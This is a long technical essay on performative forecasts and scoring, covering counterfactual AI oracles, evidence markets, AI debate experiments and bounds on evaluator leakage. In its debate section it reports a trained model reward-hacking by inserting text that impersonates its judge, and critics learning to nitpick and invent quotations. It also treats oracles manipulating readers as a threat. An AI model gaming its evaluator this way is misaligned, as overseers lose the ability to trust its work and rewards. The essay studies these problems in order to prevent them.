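A forecast can change an event even after the decision-maker has chosen what to do. Suppose the company has already hired its contractor and publishes the adviser's forecast of whether the migration will finish on time. Other departments are more willing to lend staff if the forecast is optimistic. A forecast that affects its own outcome is called performative. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the word to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as a promise, changes the world instead of describing it.

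The company will see whether the migration finishes on time, but that result is not an independent test of the forecast, because the forecast helped to produce it. The company cannot observe what would have happened if nobody had read the forecast. A warning may turn out wrong only because people acted on it, and people's belief in an optimistic forecast can be the only reason it comes true.

### A score that is highest for a wrong forecast

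Suppose that publishing a forecast q gives the migration a probability p = 0.4 + 0.3q of finishing on time, and the probability is 0.5 if the company publishes nothing. A forecast is self-consistent if it is right once people have read it. Here that means q = 0.4 + 0.3q, so q ≈ 0.571. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses self-consistency as its standard of honesty, since readers can rely on such a forecast when they make decisions.

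The expected Brier penalty is still p(1 − p) + (q − p)², but the adviser can now also reduce the first term by making the event more predictable.

| Published forecast | Probability that results | Uncertainty, p(1 − p) | Squared error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.5500 | 0.2475 | 0.0025 | −0.2500 |
| 0.571 | 0.5714 | 0.2449 | 0 | −0.2449 |
| 0.625 | 0.5875 | 0.2423 | 0.0014 | −0.2438 |
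| 0.700 | 0.6100 | 0.2379 | 0.0081 | −0.2460 |

The expected score is highest at a forecast of 0.625, although the event's real probability is then 0.5875. At $10,000 a point, the adviser gains only about $11 by exaggerating, but the gain grows quickly as the forecast's influence on the event increases. If the event's probability p were 0.1 + 0.8q, where q is the forecast, the self-consistent forecast would be 0.5, with an expected score of −0.25. Forecasting certain success would make success 90% likely and raise the expected score to −0.10, and forecasting certain failure would give the same expected score.

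Warnings go wrong in the other direction. Suppose the adviser forecasts a data breach with probability q, and staff take more care after a high forecast, so the breach's actual probability is 0.9 − 0.3q. The self-consistent forecast is 0.692, but the best-scoring one is 0.656. The adviser therefore earns more by understating the danger, which raises the probability of a breach from 0.692 to 0.703.

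### How large the error can be

Let f(q) be the event's probability after the company publishes q, and f′(q) the rate at which that probability changes as q changes. Setting the derivative of the expected Brier score to zero gives

q − f(q) = f′(q) × (q − 0.5)

In the migration example, the error is 0.3 × 0.125 = 0.0375, the gap between 0.625 and 0.5875. Since q can't be more than 0.5 away from 0.5, the error is at most half the forecast's greatest rate of influence.

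The formula also shows that honesty is rarely the best strategy. If a self-consistent forecast between 0 and 1 has the highest score, the left side is zero, so either the forecast has no influence at that point or it is exactly 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for other smooth, strictly proper scores. If the reaction f is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, the probability that a self-consistent forecast between 0 and 1 has the highest score is zero. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had already shown in a simpler model that proper scores can reward manipulating the event.

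For a yes-or-no event, a different score can make the error as small as the principal likes. In general, the factor (q − 0.5) becomes G′(q)/G″(q), where G is the bowl-shaped curve behind the score. If G(q) = e^(Kq), that ratio is 1/K. With K = 30, the error in the migration example falls to 0.01. But a small misreport near 0.75 then reduces the adviser's pay about three million times as much as the same misreport near 0.25. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with such small errors has very uneven stakes. With three or more possible outcomes, such as "on time", "late" and "abandoned", no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. When the forecaster's influence is small, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to that influence.

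They also simulated Brier-scored forecasts of five outcomes under about 950 randomly generated reactions to the forecast. On average, the best-scoring report was a straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities, about the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. The random reactions often gave the forecaster a lot of influence, so this average isn't an estimate for ordinary forecasts.

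### Learning to be self-consistent

A forecaster that ignores its own influence can do better. Suppose a model forecasts many similar migrations. The company publishes 0.5 for the first batch, and 55% finish on time. It retrains the model on those results, publishes 0.55, and 56.5% finish on time. The next forecasts are 0.565 and 0.5695, and later ones approach 0.571. At each step the model fits results that have already happened, so it can't gain by changing them. Oesterheld and colleagues show that prediction markets also end up close to a self-consistent price if each trader is too small to move the price much.

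However, more than one forecast may be self-consistent. In one example, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a bank run, and publishing 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 would make that the actual probability. Retraining ends at 0.1 if it starts just below 0.6, and at 0.9 if it starts just above. Both final forecasts are honest, but the arbitrary starting point determines whether the bank will probably survive.

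There may also be no self-consistent forecast. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a surge in infections is above 0.5, and that distancing always prevents a surge that would otherwise happen. Then a surge happens exactly when the forecast is 0.5 or lower. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that such reactions make accurate public forecasts generally impossible. Herbert Simon and, in a separate paper, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied in 1954 with proofs that a self-consistent forecast exists if reactions are continuous. The graph of a continuous f(q) from q = 0 to q = 1 has to meet the line where f(q) = q.

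Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed that a forecaster who can randomize can efficiently learn calibrated forecasts, meaning forecasts that match how often the event happens, even when a small change in the forecast causes a large change in the reaction. In the surge example, the forecaster could toss a coin to choose between 0.50 and 0.51. A surge would then follow half of the forecasts, so any check that treats 0.50 and 0.51 as the same number would find them calibrated. The forecasts would still be useless, because anyone who knew the officials' rule could predict every surge exactly. Perdomo proves that forecasts can be calibrated yet explain none of the variation in outcomes.

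### Forecasts for each possible response

The surge problem disappears if the forecaster gives one probability for each response. "No surge with distancing, a surge without it" is correct whatever the officials do. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* gives two conditions for this to work. The forecast must affect the outcome only through the response, and nothing else may affect both the response and the outcome. The first condition fails if the forecast frightens households into staying at home whatever the officials decide. The forecast for "no distancing" is then performative again, and the forecaster must also specify what households do. The second condition failed when the company privately inspected systems before calling in an emergency team.

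Conditional forecasts again give advisers a reason to steer the principal's decision, a problem Hudson's zero-sum scores address by making advisers compete. The conditional-forecasts paper shows that if the principal may react to forecasts in any way, an ordinary proper score can reward a false forecast even about the response the principal takes, not just about rejected options. For example, the principal might choose a response whose outcome is hard to predict after every honest forecast, and one whose outcome is easy to predict after certain dishonest forecasts.

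The paper offers two remedies. One pays the adviser the value of the result plus a small bonus for accuracy. Suppose finishing on time is worth 1, and contractor A has a 0.5 chance of doing so and contractor B a 0.25 chance. The company adds a bonus of 0.2 × [1 − (q − y)²], where q is the forecast probability that the hired contractor finishes on time, and y is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. An honest adviser expects to be paid 0.65, while one who gets B hired expects at most 0.41. For this remedy to work, the company must always choose the option with the best forecast, and must know a minimum gap between the values of any two options. If two contractors might be almost equally good, the accuracy bonus must be almost zero.

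The other remedy removes the uncertainty p(1 − p) from the score, so that the adviser gains nothing by reducing it. It needs at least two outcomes for each response. In the simplest case, two independent migrations have the same probability p after the same published forecast, and the penalty is the product of the two errors:

(q − y₁)(q − y₂)

Because the outcomes are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, (q − p)². The expected penalty is therefore zero for the self-consistent forecast of 0.571 and 0.0014 for 0.625. But the penalty from a single pair of migrations is noisy. At 0.571, it is 0.18 if both finish on time, 0.33 if both are late, and −0.24 if only one is late. The method can't score a one-off event, and when several forecasts are self-consistent, it gives the forecaster no reason to prefer any of them.

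### The counterfactual oracle

Another approach is to score forecasts only when they can't have had any influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed this for an AI "oracle", a system that does nothing except answer questions. They feared that a capable oracle would choose answers that manipulate its readers. Their counterfactual oracle works like this:

1. The oracle writes an answer that nobody has yet seen.
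2. A random draw decides, with a small probability, to erase the answer.
3. If the draw spares the answer, the oracle's turn ends with a reward of zero, and only then do people read it.
4. If the draw erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle with a proper score.

The oracle can earn a reward only when its answer is erased before anyone reads it, so its best answer is the probability of the event given that nobody reads the answer. In those cases, the answer can't affect the outcome through its readers. Readers still react to the answers they see, but those cases don't count towards the reward. There is also only one right answer, so the oracle can't choose among several self-fulfilling ones.

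In the migration example, the oracle would answer 0.5, but publishing that answer would raise the probability to 0.55. Armstrong and O'Rourke found a similar gap when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a company would have earned 6 with no visible forecast, publishing a forecast changed its profit to 70% of 6 plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to answer 6, so the company earned 7.8. The self-consistent forecast would have been 10.5. The network's error fell to zero in erased cases but not in the cases people read.

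The oracle learns only from erased answers. If the draw erases one answer in a hundred, it takes about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers, and people have to do without those 1,000. As with random audits, the company would have to multiply a paid adviser's score by a hundred to keep the incentive the same.

There must also be an outcome to check after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if doctors try the treatment after an erasure, without having read the advice. The design therefore doesn't help with a question that nobody can settle, and the city must still wait until 2100 for a score.

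Forecasts can still influence the outcome in other ways. The automated checker reads the oracle's answer, so it must be impossible to manipulate. The owners also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If the first oracle takes this into account, it will predict a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the system's planning model. Nobody then has to go without an answer, but the forecast is only as good as the model's representation of a world without that answer.

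### Which world should the forecast describe?

Heitzig (2026) objects in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world, because it assumes nobody has read it and every reader knows that is false. This objection is fair for the migration forecast, which other departments use to plan for what will actually happen. It is weaker for warnings, because staff who hear about a possible breach want to know how likely it is if they do nothing, and a good warning should stop being true once they act.

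Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range instead of a single number. Under some conditions on how people react, one end of the range is the probability of the event if the oracle gives no forecast. The other end is the self-consistent forecast reached by repeated updating from that probability. For the migration, the range is 0.50 to 0.57. A fixed rule determines the range, so the oracle has no choice to exploit. But the rule can leave out important self-consistent forecasts. In Heitzig's example, a startup has a 0.4 chance of success without a forecast, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are all self-consistent. The range is 0.1 to 0.4, so the founder never learns that a forecast of 0.9 would also have been accurate. A wider version of the rule includes all three, but the founder then learns only that her chance is between 0.1 and 0.9.

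In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose preventing a forecast's consequences from influencing the forecaster's training. Their proposed model learns from a fixed dataset. It can predict the effects of publishing a forecast, but its developers may not reward it for those effects or choose between versions based on how their published forecasts turned out. This rule matters because, as Hudson notes, competition between models can favour those that influence events even if nobody trains them to. When several forecasts are self-consistent, separate code chooses among them using written rules that people can audit.

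The argument is theoretical, and choosing a self-consistent forecast still requires knowing how people would react to each candidate forecast. Heitzig lists this as an open problem, because we can observe an outcome only for the forecast that is published.

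## Can advisers supply the evidence that settles the question?

Most of the remedies so far stop an adviser from influencing the label used to score its report, by leaving the report out, erasing it, or scoring it against something fixed in advance. That can waste what the adviser knows. Someone who has found a test that a contractor's backup script would fail has more to offer than a forecast, and the company would like to use that test in setting the label. Some schemes therefore let advisers submit evidence openly, but either cap how far one person's evidence can move the label or pay someone else to challenge it.

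### A market that closes on its evidence

Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, use the example of deciding which language model is better at a particular task. No future event will settle that, and published test questions soon leak into the data that new models learn from. With two models, A and B, their market works like this:

1. A trader arrives and sees the current probability that A will win, along with all the evidence so far.
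2. She can change the probability, submit evidence, or do both. A piece of evidence is a question with its correct answer, and it supports any model that answers correctly.
3. A checker rejects questions that are irrelevant, wrong or duplicates.
4. The market closes when it has accepted K questions.
5. The operator calculates the share of questions each model got right and draws the winner at random, with better odds for the model with the higher share.
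6. The operator pays traders according to the probabilities they gave to the winner.

If a and b are the two shares, the probability of drawing A is

e^(a/τ) / [e^(a/τ) + e^(b/τ)]

where τ, the temperature, controls how strongly the draw follows the evidence. Settling a market from what its own participants submit is called endogenous resolution. The self-resolving market does this with the last forecast, while this one uses a pile of questions that anyone can inspect.

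As in other markets of this type, a trader earns the improvement in logarithmic score over the previous forecast. The new feature is that the dollar value of a point, β, falls as good evidence accumulates. Suppose a trader moves the winner's probability from q′ to q, and her evidence lowers the value of a point from β′ to β. She receives

β ln q − β′ ln q′

Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so lowering β raises her payment. If A's probability is 0.55 and her question lowers β from $1,000 to $990, she collects $5.98 if A wins or $7.99 if B wins, without changing the probability. She cannot lose money under this rule if she supplies only evidence. She also earns more when the market is undecided. The same question would earn her an average of $6.88 at a probability of 0.55, but only $3.67 at 0.88.

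### The price of a label that is hard to move

Suppose model A answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 60. The table shows how the temperature changes the draw. The third column shows the effect of replacing one question that both models answer with one that only A answers.

| Temperature | Chance that A wins | Effect of one question in 100 | Chance that A wins if it answers everything and B nothing |
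|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 1 percentage point | Over 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.25 points | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.505 | 0.025 points | 0.525 |

A high temperature limits any one trader's influence on the label, but it also makes the label less responsive to the facts. At a temperature of 1, a trader who is certain that A is better should still report about 0.55, because she is forecasting the random draw that determines the label.

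The incentive guarantee depends on this protection. Hossain and colleagues prove that a trader who holds m of the K questions can shift the models' probabilities by a total of at most m/(τK). This limits what she can gain by withholding evidence, and the operator can make that limit as small as it likes by raising the temperature τ. If the operator will instead observe a real outcome, submitting everything is strictly best for her.

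The limit is weak at useful temperatures. Suppose a market starts at $1,000 a point and one trader holds 5 of the 100 questions. The formula caps her gain from withholding at about $22 at a temperature of 10, $354 at a temperature of 1, and $17,000 at a temperature of 0.1. The market's operator can lose at most $693, so the last cap guarantees nothing. Only the cap at a temperature of 10 is much of a guarantee, and at that temperature the draw is nearly a coin toss. These are worst cases, and real gains would usually be far smaller.

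Hossain and colleagues reasonably reply that the draw exists to settle the payments, and whoever set up the market can ignore it and read the evidence directly. The comparison between A's 80% and B's 60% is informative at any temperature, as long as traders submitted all the evidence they had.

The quality of that evidence depends on the proof's assumptions. The proof assumes that traders already hold their questions at no cost, that they can withhold questions but not invent them, and that each trader arrives only once. Suppose Dana already owns shares that pay $1,000 if A wins, and then finds a question that only B can answer. If she withholds it and a neutral question takes its place, her shares gain about $10 in value at a temperature of 0.1, or $2.50 at a temperature of 1. She also has a reason to search only for questions on which A is strong. Her questions could all be relevant, correct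 and new, and still favor A as a group. Hossain and colleagues list the cost of finding evidence as an open problem.

The suggested measure of quality also distorts the scores. It divides the number of models that fail a question by the number that succeed, and gives no credit if all of them fail. With two models, a question earns credit only if exactly one of them answers it correctly. Suppose that on ordinary questions A alone succeeds 25% of the time, B alone 5%, and both 55%, which gives the earlier totals of 80% for A and 60% for B. If traders submit only questions that earn credit, A will get 83% of them right and B 17%. This preserves the models' order but more than triples the gap between them.

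### Who checks the evidence?

Hossain and colleagues reject peer prediction as a way to check submissions because the checkers may also be trading. Someone who owns shares in A would approve only the questions that favour A. Someone who plans to trade later would reject everything, because each accepted question leaves less to earn. Paying checkers enough to outweigh these interests could be very expensive.

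They give the job to a language model instead. The model accepts or rejects each question and gives its reasons. For a limited time, anyone can challenge the decision by staking money. If several people want to, an auction gives the right to whoever offers the largest stake, and that person writes a counter-argument. The model then decides again based on the whole exchange. If it reverses its decision, the challenger gets the stake back with a small reward. If not, the platform keeps the stake.

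The argument that only people who know of a real mistake will risk their money is less convincing when the challenger owns shares. If Dana owns shares that pay $10,000 when A wins, then at a temperature of 0.1 she gains about $100 by getting one of B's questions replaced by a neutral one. With a $20 stake, a baseless challenge is worth making if she has better than a one-in-six chance of persuading the model. The auction may even favour her, because the trader with the most at stake can afford the highest bid. Hossain and colleagues recommend limits on stakes for similar reasons, and acknowledge that the model remains a single point of failure.

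### Paying for explanations

An adviser can also supply reasons. As with the two people who each flipped a biased coin, two matching forecasts justify a more confident forecast only if they rest on different evidence. A sentence of explanation can show whether they do, which the numbers alone can't.

Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me Why*, model how much explanations add to forecasts when experts' information overlaps. If the overlap between any two experts is one half, an unlimited number of forecasts without explanations are worth only as much as those of two independent experts. Explanations let each new expert separate new information from what the others have already used. If the second expert adds half as much as the first, and each later one adds about 71% as much as the one before, the total rises to the equivalent of 2.7 independent experts. If each adds only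 half as much as the one before, the total is still two, but explanations get there with fewer experts.

In this scheme, experts report one at a time to a supervisor, who updates a forecast after each report. Each expert is paid for how much their report improves the supervisor's logarithmic score, and the supervisor is paid for accuracy at every step. These payments alone don't lead experts to explain their numbers, because a trusted number changes the forecast just as much and takes less work. The supervisor therefore commits in advance to ignoring any number that comes without reasons. The principal must also pay experts enough per point of improvement to make writing out their reasons worth the effort.

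If everyone else is honest, an expert then does strictly best by reporting their number honestly. But the expert earns no more for giving their real reasons than for giving false ones that lead the supervisor to the same number. For example, an engineer who relied on gossip could cite an old project report instead. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest also paying each expert a share of the supervisor's later success, since false reasons would mislead the experts who come next.

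When nobody will see the outcome, the principal can read the explanations and settle the payments as the self-resolving market does, using its own final belief as the label. Experts then earn money for moving the principal towards what it ends up believing. Later experts can correct a misleading explanation, which is harder to do with a number given without one. But the experts have been trying to influence that final belief throughout the process, whereas an evidence market at least counts answers that someone can check. Neither paper tests its scheme on people.

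*Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes a market in which participants trade with play money and share what they know in a chat. A random draw settles the market, with probabilities set by the final price. The paper argues that people could easily come to share their information and trade as if the truth would decide the outcome. But the payment rule doesn't tie the final price to the facts, so the scheme depends on participants expecting each other to do this.

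### Paying someone to object

In debate, two advisers argue before a judge, whose verdict is the label, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The method is not designed to limit an adviser's influence on the label. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

The case for having advisers oppose each other is that each has a reason to find flaws in the other's claims. Suppose contractor A's adviser writes that the backups have never failed. The judge would have to read a year of logs to be sure. Contractor B's adviser has an incentive to read them and can point to the night in March when a backup failed, so the judge has to check only one line. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a formal version of this result. If both sides argue perfectly, a judge limited to quick calculations can correctly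 settle any question in PSPACE, a class of problems that need only a moderate amount of memory but may take astronomically long to solve directly.

Real debaters don't play perfectly, and *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) warns that both sides may do best with arguments too complicated for the judge to follow. A newer design, prover-estimator debate, is meant to stop a dishonest side from winning with an argument whose flaw takes far more computing power to find than to hide. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), it succeeds under certain stability assumptions. The paper adds that the transcript of even an honest debate can reveal information the principal would not want disclosed.

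### Do human judges get closer to the truth?

Experiments usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is correct half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which judges became less accurate with more capable consultants because they agreed with those consultants more often. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI advisers. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%.

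*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant instead of a debate, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group began below chance, so part of its gain could come from unsure people guessing again, and its final accuracy was not much better than chance. When several judges voted with different weights, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was far from statistically significant.

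The critics' best evidence comes from *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 369 people debates about who committed the crime in one of four detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: padding, jargon, logical fallacies, or repeated emphasis on an early impression. The trick moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not its suspect was guilty. Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side was using a trick, and they chose that side less often than the others did (48% against 63%).

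This is a real weakness, though the study's design made it hard for opposition to help. Liu and colleagues wrote an ordinary debate, then rewrote only the manipulated side's speeches, so the opponent never got to reply "that is jargon" or "that doesn't follow". They also kept only manipulations that swayed at least one of six language models and put none off. A principal can conclude from the result that judges are open to manipulation, but not how much of it a live opponent would undo.

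Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Each of the four stories kept the same speaking order throughout, so the difference may partly reflect which stories were harder. Liu and colleagues suggest improving debate by giving judges checklists that ask about the evidence and the logic before the verdict. Participants who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their choice were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest.

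### Model judges, and what happens when winning pays

Results with language models as judges are more mixed. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. In its version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the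 critic's objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a principal can test whether both conditions hold on questions with known answers before relying on a debate. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

If the proposer earns 1 when the judge accepts its solution and 0 otherwise, its incentive to give a right answer, or truthful margin, is the chance that the judge accepts a right answer minus the chance that it accepts a wrong one. In the three successful pairings, debate cut the acceptance of wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed the acceptance of right ones, so the margin grew by about 0.07 to 0.10.

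That is an average over the mistakes the proposer happened to make. A proposer that learns from its rewards will look for the mistakes the judge accepts most readily. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind by training a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model's verdict as the only measure of correctness. Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. It had learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. When the same model also played a critic, which gained whatever reward the solver lost, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%.

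The stability matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because a principal without the true answers can't tell when to stop training. But opposition created a new way to cheat. In early runs, the critic won almost every time by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. They think debate training will probably teach players to exploit the judge unless the designer restricts them. Critics told to confirm correct solutions learned to nitpick just as much as critics told to attack, because only attacks earned reward. When the judge couldn't reason step by step, critics invented quotations.

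Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, had a model write many solutions and kept the ones a judge rated highest, to approximate training with less compute. On programming problems, selecting more strongly for the judge's approval lowered accuracy, and adding a critic reversed this. Also selecting the most effective critiques brought no significant further gain. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, by contrast, a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver was no better than no critic. One possible reason is that picking the best of ten or twenty solutions optimizes against the judge much less than a full training run does, so an untrained critic is enough.

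All of these tests used questions with known answers so that accuracy could be measured. Kenton and colleagues expect model judges to find it much harder to tell persuasion from sound reasoning on matters of judgement. A company can hold a debate about whether contractor B would have done a better job, but it will have no known answer to check the result against.

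## How much influence over its own label can a report have before honesty stops paying?

In the experiment with detective stories, a rhetorical trick moved judges' verdicts by 8.6 percentage points. For an adviser paid according to the verdict, whether such a trick is worthwhile depends on how much honesty was worth to begin with and what else the adviser stands to gain. Della Penna combines these quantities in a single condition that a company can use to work out how much influence it can tolerate. The condition protects simple recommendations much better than probability forecasts.

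### Measuring the influence

The total variation distance between two sets of probabilities is the largest difference between their probabilities for any one event. For a pass-or-fail label, it is the difference in the chance of a pass. If an independent review would pass a migration 70% of the time and the review the company uses passes it 62% of the time, the distance is 0.08. With more than two possible results, the events include combinations such as "late or abandoned", and the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in the probability of each result.

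Leakage, written ε, is the largest total variation distance between the actual label and the reference label, which the adviser's own report can't directly affect. The maximum is over every report the adviser could submit, set of signals and decision the company could make. Each comparison holds the decision fixed, so leakage excludes any influence the adviser has by changing who gets hired. Because leakage is a maximum, an average effect such as the 8.6 points is only a lower limit on it.

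Suppose the adviser's payment varies by at most L with the label. If two label distributions are ε apart, we can pair their random draws so that all but a share ε match. For the two reviews above, 92 of every 100 verdicts would match. The payment is the same when the labels match and differs by at most L when they don't, so the expected payments differ by at most Lε.

That limit applies twice. Replacing the reference label with the actual one can lower the expected payment for an honest report by Lε, and it can raise the expected payment for a lie by Lε. Therefore

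actual truthful margin ≥ truthful margin against the reference label − 2Lε

### Manipulating an evaluator and pandering to one

Della Penna shows with a small example that both losses can happen at once. Suppose the company pays $1 for a forecast above 0.5 if the migration passes its review, and $1 for a forecast of 0.5 or lower if it fails. The adviser believes the chance of a pass is exactly 0.5. Against the reference label, every report earns 50 cents on average, so the margin is zero. The table adds a leakage of 0.10.

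| Evaluator | Honest report of 0.5 | False report of 0.6 | Gain from lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the reference label | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.00 |
| Leans towards a pass only if the report predicts one | $0.50 | $0.60 | $0.10 |
| Always leans towards a pass | $0.40 | $0.60 | $0.20 |

In the last row, the report has no effect on the label. The evaluator is lenient, and an adviser who knows this earns more by predicting lenient labels. Della Penna's definition of leakage therefore includes any fixed bias in the evaluator as well as the adviser's influence.

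A narrower definition would compare only the labels that follow two different reports by the same adviser. A fixed bias then cancels, and the loss is at most Lε. But an honest forecast would then be a forecast of the lenient evaluator's label. The company had the same problem when it asked about success but scored the answers with easy tests.

### Less leakage or more money?

Let m be the smallest truthful margin against the reference label, over every lie the adviser could tell. Let D be the most that a lie could gain the adviser outside the payment, such as a referral fee. Honesty is certain to be the adviser's best choice if

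m > D + 2Lε

Suppose m is 0.20, D is 0.05, L is 1 and ε is 0.10. The right-hand side is 0.25, so the condition fails. Leakage would have to fall below (0.20 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.075, so a trick worth 8.6 percentage points would be too much. An evaluator with this much leakage could reward lying more than honesty, and the company can't rule out that it has such an evaluator, though failing the condition doesn't prove that the adviser will lie.

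One remedy is to base some payments on the reference label itself. The company might normally use an automated evaluator that could have seen the adviser's report, but sometimes use a panel that certainly hasn't. If it uses the panel with probability p, leakage falls to (1 − p)ε. In the example, p must be more than 25%. This resembles the earlier audits, except that the panel only has to produce the reference label and doesn't have to know the truth.

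The draw must not depend on the report. If the company sends only suspicious-looking reports to the panel, the adviser will write lies that don't look suspicious. Fining advisers whenever the two labels disagree is also risky, because two honest evaluations of the same work will sometimes disagree by chance.

If the automated evaluation costs $50 and the panel costs $2,000, using the panel a quarter of the time brings the average cost to about $540. Each 0.01 of leakage removed costs $195. Della Penna concludes that the company should buy just enough protection to meet the condition or none at all, since cutting leakage from 0.10 to 0.08 costs $390 and still does not guarantee honesty. That is right about the guarantee, but partial protection can still help in practice. Lower leakage reduces the most an adviser can gain by lying, and fewer advisers will look for a way to lie when the possible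 gain is smaller.

The other remedy is to increase the payments. This works against an outside interest, which doesn't grow with the payments, but not against leakage, because larger payments also increase the gain from influencing the label. The table uses the same m and D.

| Leakage | Pay per point | Margin | Largest loss to leakage | Outside interest | Remaining margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
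| 0.08 | $1,000 | $200 | $160 | $50 | −$10 |
| 0.08 | $10,000 | $2,000 | $1,600 | $50 | $350 |
| 0.10 | $1,000 | $200 | $200 | $50 | −$50 |
| 0.10 | $10,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $50 | −$50 |
| 0.12 | $1,000 | $200 | $240 | $50 | −$90 |
| 0.12 | $10,000 | $2,000 | $2,400 | $50 | −$450 |

With leakage of 0.08, raising the pay by a little over a quarter is enough to make honesty pay. At 0.10 no raise is enough, and above 0.10 more money makes the worst case worse. Below 0.10, raising the pay works only if the outside interest is independent of the pay. For example, a vendor whose contract grows with the company's budget has more to gain from a lie when the budget rises.

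### Small lies about a probability

The condition requires a positive smallest margin m, which a probability forecast doesn't have. Under the Brier score, a misreport of size d worsens the adviser's expected score by d², which can be as close to zero as the adviser likes. So no positive amount of leakage satisfies the condition, even for an adviser with no outside interest.

Della Penna's paper doesn't include the calculation that follows, but it takes only one step from the bound. Instead of asking about every lie at once, apply the bound to a single misreport. Brier payments vary by at most 1, so a misreport of size d can't be profitable if

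d² > D + 2ε

With no outside interest and leakage of 0.01, this rules out only misreports larger than √0.02, or about 0.14. An adviser who believes 0.70 might still gain by reporting anything from 0.56 to 0.84. To guarantee a forecast within 0.05 of the adviser's belief, the company would have to keep leakage below 0.00125. With leakage still at 0.01, an outside interest of 0.05 would raise the limit on misreports from 0.14 to 0.26.

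These limits are more cautious than necessary for some beliefs. If an adviser believes 0.5 and reports honestly, the Brier payment is the same whatever the label turns out to be, so influence over the label is worth nothing without a misreport. An exact calculation for this adviser shows that leakage of 0.01 can't make a misreport larger than 0.02 profitable. In Della Penna's Brier example, an adviser who believes 0.5 reports 0.6, which moves the label's probability to 0.6. The gain is only 0.01, compared with 0.10 under the cruder payment in the table of evaluators. For beliefs close to 0 or 1, the payment depends heavily on the label, and the exact limit is about 0.13, so the general bound is nearly right.

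The logarithmic score does worse because its penalty has no upper limit. This makes L infinite, so the bound gives no protection unless the company caps the penalty.

A company that wants a firm guarantee can ask a coarser question. Suppose the adviser's signal implies a probability of either 0.7 or 0.3, and the company accepts only those two answers. Giving the wrong one lowers the adviser's expected payment by 0.4² = 0.16, and the payment for either answer varies by only 0.40. Honesty is then safe with leakage of up to 0.16 / 0.80 = 0.20. This depends on the adviser having only two possible beliefs, because someone who believed 0.5 would expect the same payment from either answer.

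### Combining several labels

A company can build a label from several sources, such as tests, an audit and a panel. Under the logarithmic score, adding a source raises the truthful margin by the amount of information the new source gives about the adviser's signal beyond what the existing sources give. But each source may also add leakage.

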